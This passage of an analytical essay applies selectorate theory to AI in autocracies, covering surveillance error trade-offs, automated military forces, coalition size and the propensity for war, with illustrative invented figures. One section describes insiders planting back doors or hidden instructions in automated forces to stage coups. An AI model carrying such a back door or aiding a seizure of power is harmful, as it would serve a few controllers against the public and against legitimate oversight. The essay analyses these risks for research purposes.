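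If an AI system for detecting plots often accused the wrong people, even loyal supporters would feel unsafe, and the ruler would have to pay them more to keep their support than if the system identified only real plotters.

### New wealth and new allies

A ruler can also weaken established supporters by finding new ones. Kaire suggests that AI companies could give Xi Jinping another base of support, drawing on his research on dictatorships that opened their economies to private business. In those countries, new business owners threatened the old elite's influence. Rulers often reassured the elite by repressing the opposition when it was strong enough to stage a coup, as Mexico's presidents did, but had no need to when the elite was weak. Kaire estimates that human rights abuses rose in about half of all autocracies after liberalisation.

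That evidence concerns privatisation and trade, and applying it to AI is conjecture. New allies would enlarge S, the pool from which the ruler can choose, but would not necessarily reduce W. In the earlier junta, a leader who needed 10 of 20 eligible people had a wartime advantage of 3 over a challenger. If 20 technology executives joined the pool, S would double and the advantage would rise to 5.5, because each officer would be easier to replace.

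### The errors that surveillance makes

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that predictive surveillance can give rulers this much control. Any such system needs a threshold for flagging someone as suspicious. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also many innocent people, whose treatment creates new grievances. A high threshold spares the innocent but lets real opponents organise unseen. They call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and better software can reduce the errors but can't remove the need to choose.

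The problem is worst when real threats are rare. In their example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will probably catch all or nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alert in a thousand is correct. People also change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials alter the data to please their superiors. Von Knebel expects AI to let dictators process the information that overwhelmed Soviet planners, but this would help them little if the information were false.

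China's health codes, which decided who could travel during the pandemic, illustrate both kinds of trouble. They confined some people by mistake, and in 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. The surveillance also failed to prevent street protests before Xi dropped the controls that December. Iran installed cameras to enforce its dress code for women, but they did not prevent the mass protests of January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign militias. Iran's rulers still needed people willing to shoot, so cameras alone had done little to reduce the number of armed supporters they depended on.

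Other evidence shows that surveillance can reduce unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined data on unrest in China since the early 2010s with government contracts for facial recognition. Local unrest led to more purchases, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The two accounts are compatible, because cameras may prevent many small protests and still fail against a nationwide one. But the study is about citizens, so it bears only indirectly on W. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that leaders tend to widen their coalitions when the public is the main danger, so a ruler who can contain protests has less reason to widen the coalition.

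The calibration dilemma should also be milder when a ruler watches the elite. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at tracking people the state has already identified. Suppose the same system watches 1,000 senior officials, ten of whom are plotting. It would flag about ten plotters and ten loyal officials, so about half its alerts would be right. But wrongly arresting a garrison commander is far more dangerous than wrongly stopping a commuter, and ten such mistakes could frighten the rest of the coalition into demanding more or moving against the ruler first.

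### Who controls the machines

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could build a military and police force of fully loyal drones and robots. It also warns that automated forces could make coups more likely. Insiders could plant hidden instructions or a back door in the systems, and a foreign enemy could hack them. The danger could come from employees of the companies that build the systems, or from leaders already in office who use them to seize more power. A group outside the state might also build its own automated force.

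If an AI control system replaced military commanders, a coup that once needed many officers might need only a few engineers. Suppose a coup needs all five commanders near the capital to join, and each has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. If they decided independently, the chance that all five would join is about 0.24 per cent. A single control system with a 1 per cent chance of being subverted would make the risk about four times as high. Commanders usually watch what others do before choosing a side, so the 0.24 per cent figure is probably too low, but coups could still become more likely even with fewer potential plotters.

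The ruler would also have to keep those engineers happy. The winning coalition (W) might shrink without reaching one person, and outsiders might find its new members harder to identify than generals.

### What a smaller coalition could mean for war

None of these works tests how a coalition reduced by AI would affect decisions to fight, so what follows is inferred from the earlier models. The table uses the same invented numbers as before for a one-party leader who needed the support of 200 of 1,000 people until automation cut that number to 25. The chance of a strong challenger is still 30 per cent, and the extra war effort still raises the chance of victory by 20 percentage points and uses a tenth of the state's resources.

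| W (invented numbers) | Keeps office in peace | After victory | After defeat | Extra war effort, for each supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 0% | Worth 0.2, costs 0.05 |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Worth 0.2, costs 0.4 |

With 25 supporters, the leader would be safe in office even after a defeat, and the supporters would rather have the money than better odds of winning. Selectorate theory therefore predicts that the leader would choose opponents less carefully and put less effort into fighting them.

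This result assumes that 1,000 people remain eligible for the coalition. If only the 30 people who understood the control systems were eligible, a defector would have a five in six chance of a place in the next leader's coalition. The leader's advantage during a war would then be about −0.13, and only a victory would keep the leader in office. A small group of indispensable specialists could make a ruler less secure than a large party does.

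Automated weapons could also make it easier for leaders who still depend on voters to start wars. Democratic leaders seem especially reluctant to accept deaths among their own soldiers, and using machines in their place would prevent some of those deaths. But the enemy could still kill civilians, and a war that raised prices could lose a party as much support as the Republicans lost over the Iran war.

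AI could also make office more valuable, mostly by increasing the state's revenue. In the earlier model of private rewards, reducing W from 200 to 25 would raise what the leader keeps only from about 88 to 90 out of 100. If automation multiplied revenue by ten, the leader would keep about 900 out of 1,000. In Debs and Goemans's terms, this raises I − O, the difference in value between being in office and being out of it. With a war cost of 0.05, a leader for whom that difference is 0.5 prefers war to an even split only if war raises the chance of staying in power by more than ten percentage points. If the difference is 5, the threshold falls to one point.

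A more valuable office makes a leader more careful about a war that would lower the chance of keeping it. War would lower that chance for a ruler whom surveillance has made almost impossible to remove from within the country. The inference that such a ruler would be careful conflicts with the prediction that small-coalition leaders choose their wars carelessly, and the conflict matters most in a confrontation with a stronger state. But if a rival's AGI threatened to remove the ruler anyway, a more valuable office would give the ruler more reason to act first.

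Lower coup risk would also remove one motive for conflict, since a ruler with few officers has less need to keep them busy abroad. But he would no longer need to weaken his army to protect himself. In the earlier example, a ruler with a coup-proofed army had a 15 per cent risk of removal in peace and 42 per cent if he went to war. If loyal machines gave him the same safety in peacetime and an army that won 70 per cent of the time, war would raise his risk only to about 27 per cent. He would still be safer at peace, but other motives, such as territory or fear of a rival, would more easily lead him to fight.

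### How researchers could test these inferences

Martínez Pérez's data would allow a first test of the prediction about opponents. Researchers could check whether regimes started more disputes, or disputes they were less likely to win, after adopting AI surveillance. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because Beraja and colleagues found that unrest leads governments to buy the technology, and unrest may also affect their foreign policy. Researchers could instead study regimes that adopted it mainly because a foreign supplier offered it, although the supplier might also have sent weapons or diplomatic support.

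The claim about war effort will take longer to test, since it requires wars of similar difficulty between states with different levels of automation. The claim that AI shrinks coalitions is easier to check. If rulers need their officers less, pay and privileges for the officer corps should fall after adoption, unless purges have forced rulers to pay the remaining officers more. Researchers could also use V-Dem's work on the groups that help keep each regime in power to see whether armies or party officials drop out of the coalition, or whether technology firms join it.

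No state has automated enough of its armed forces to test the prediction about coups. If rulers began to divide control of their drones among rival agencies, as they now divide their troops, that would be an early sign that they fear the people who run the drones much as they feared their generals. Dividing control would also bring back the poor coordination that makes coup-proofed armies lose wars.
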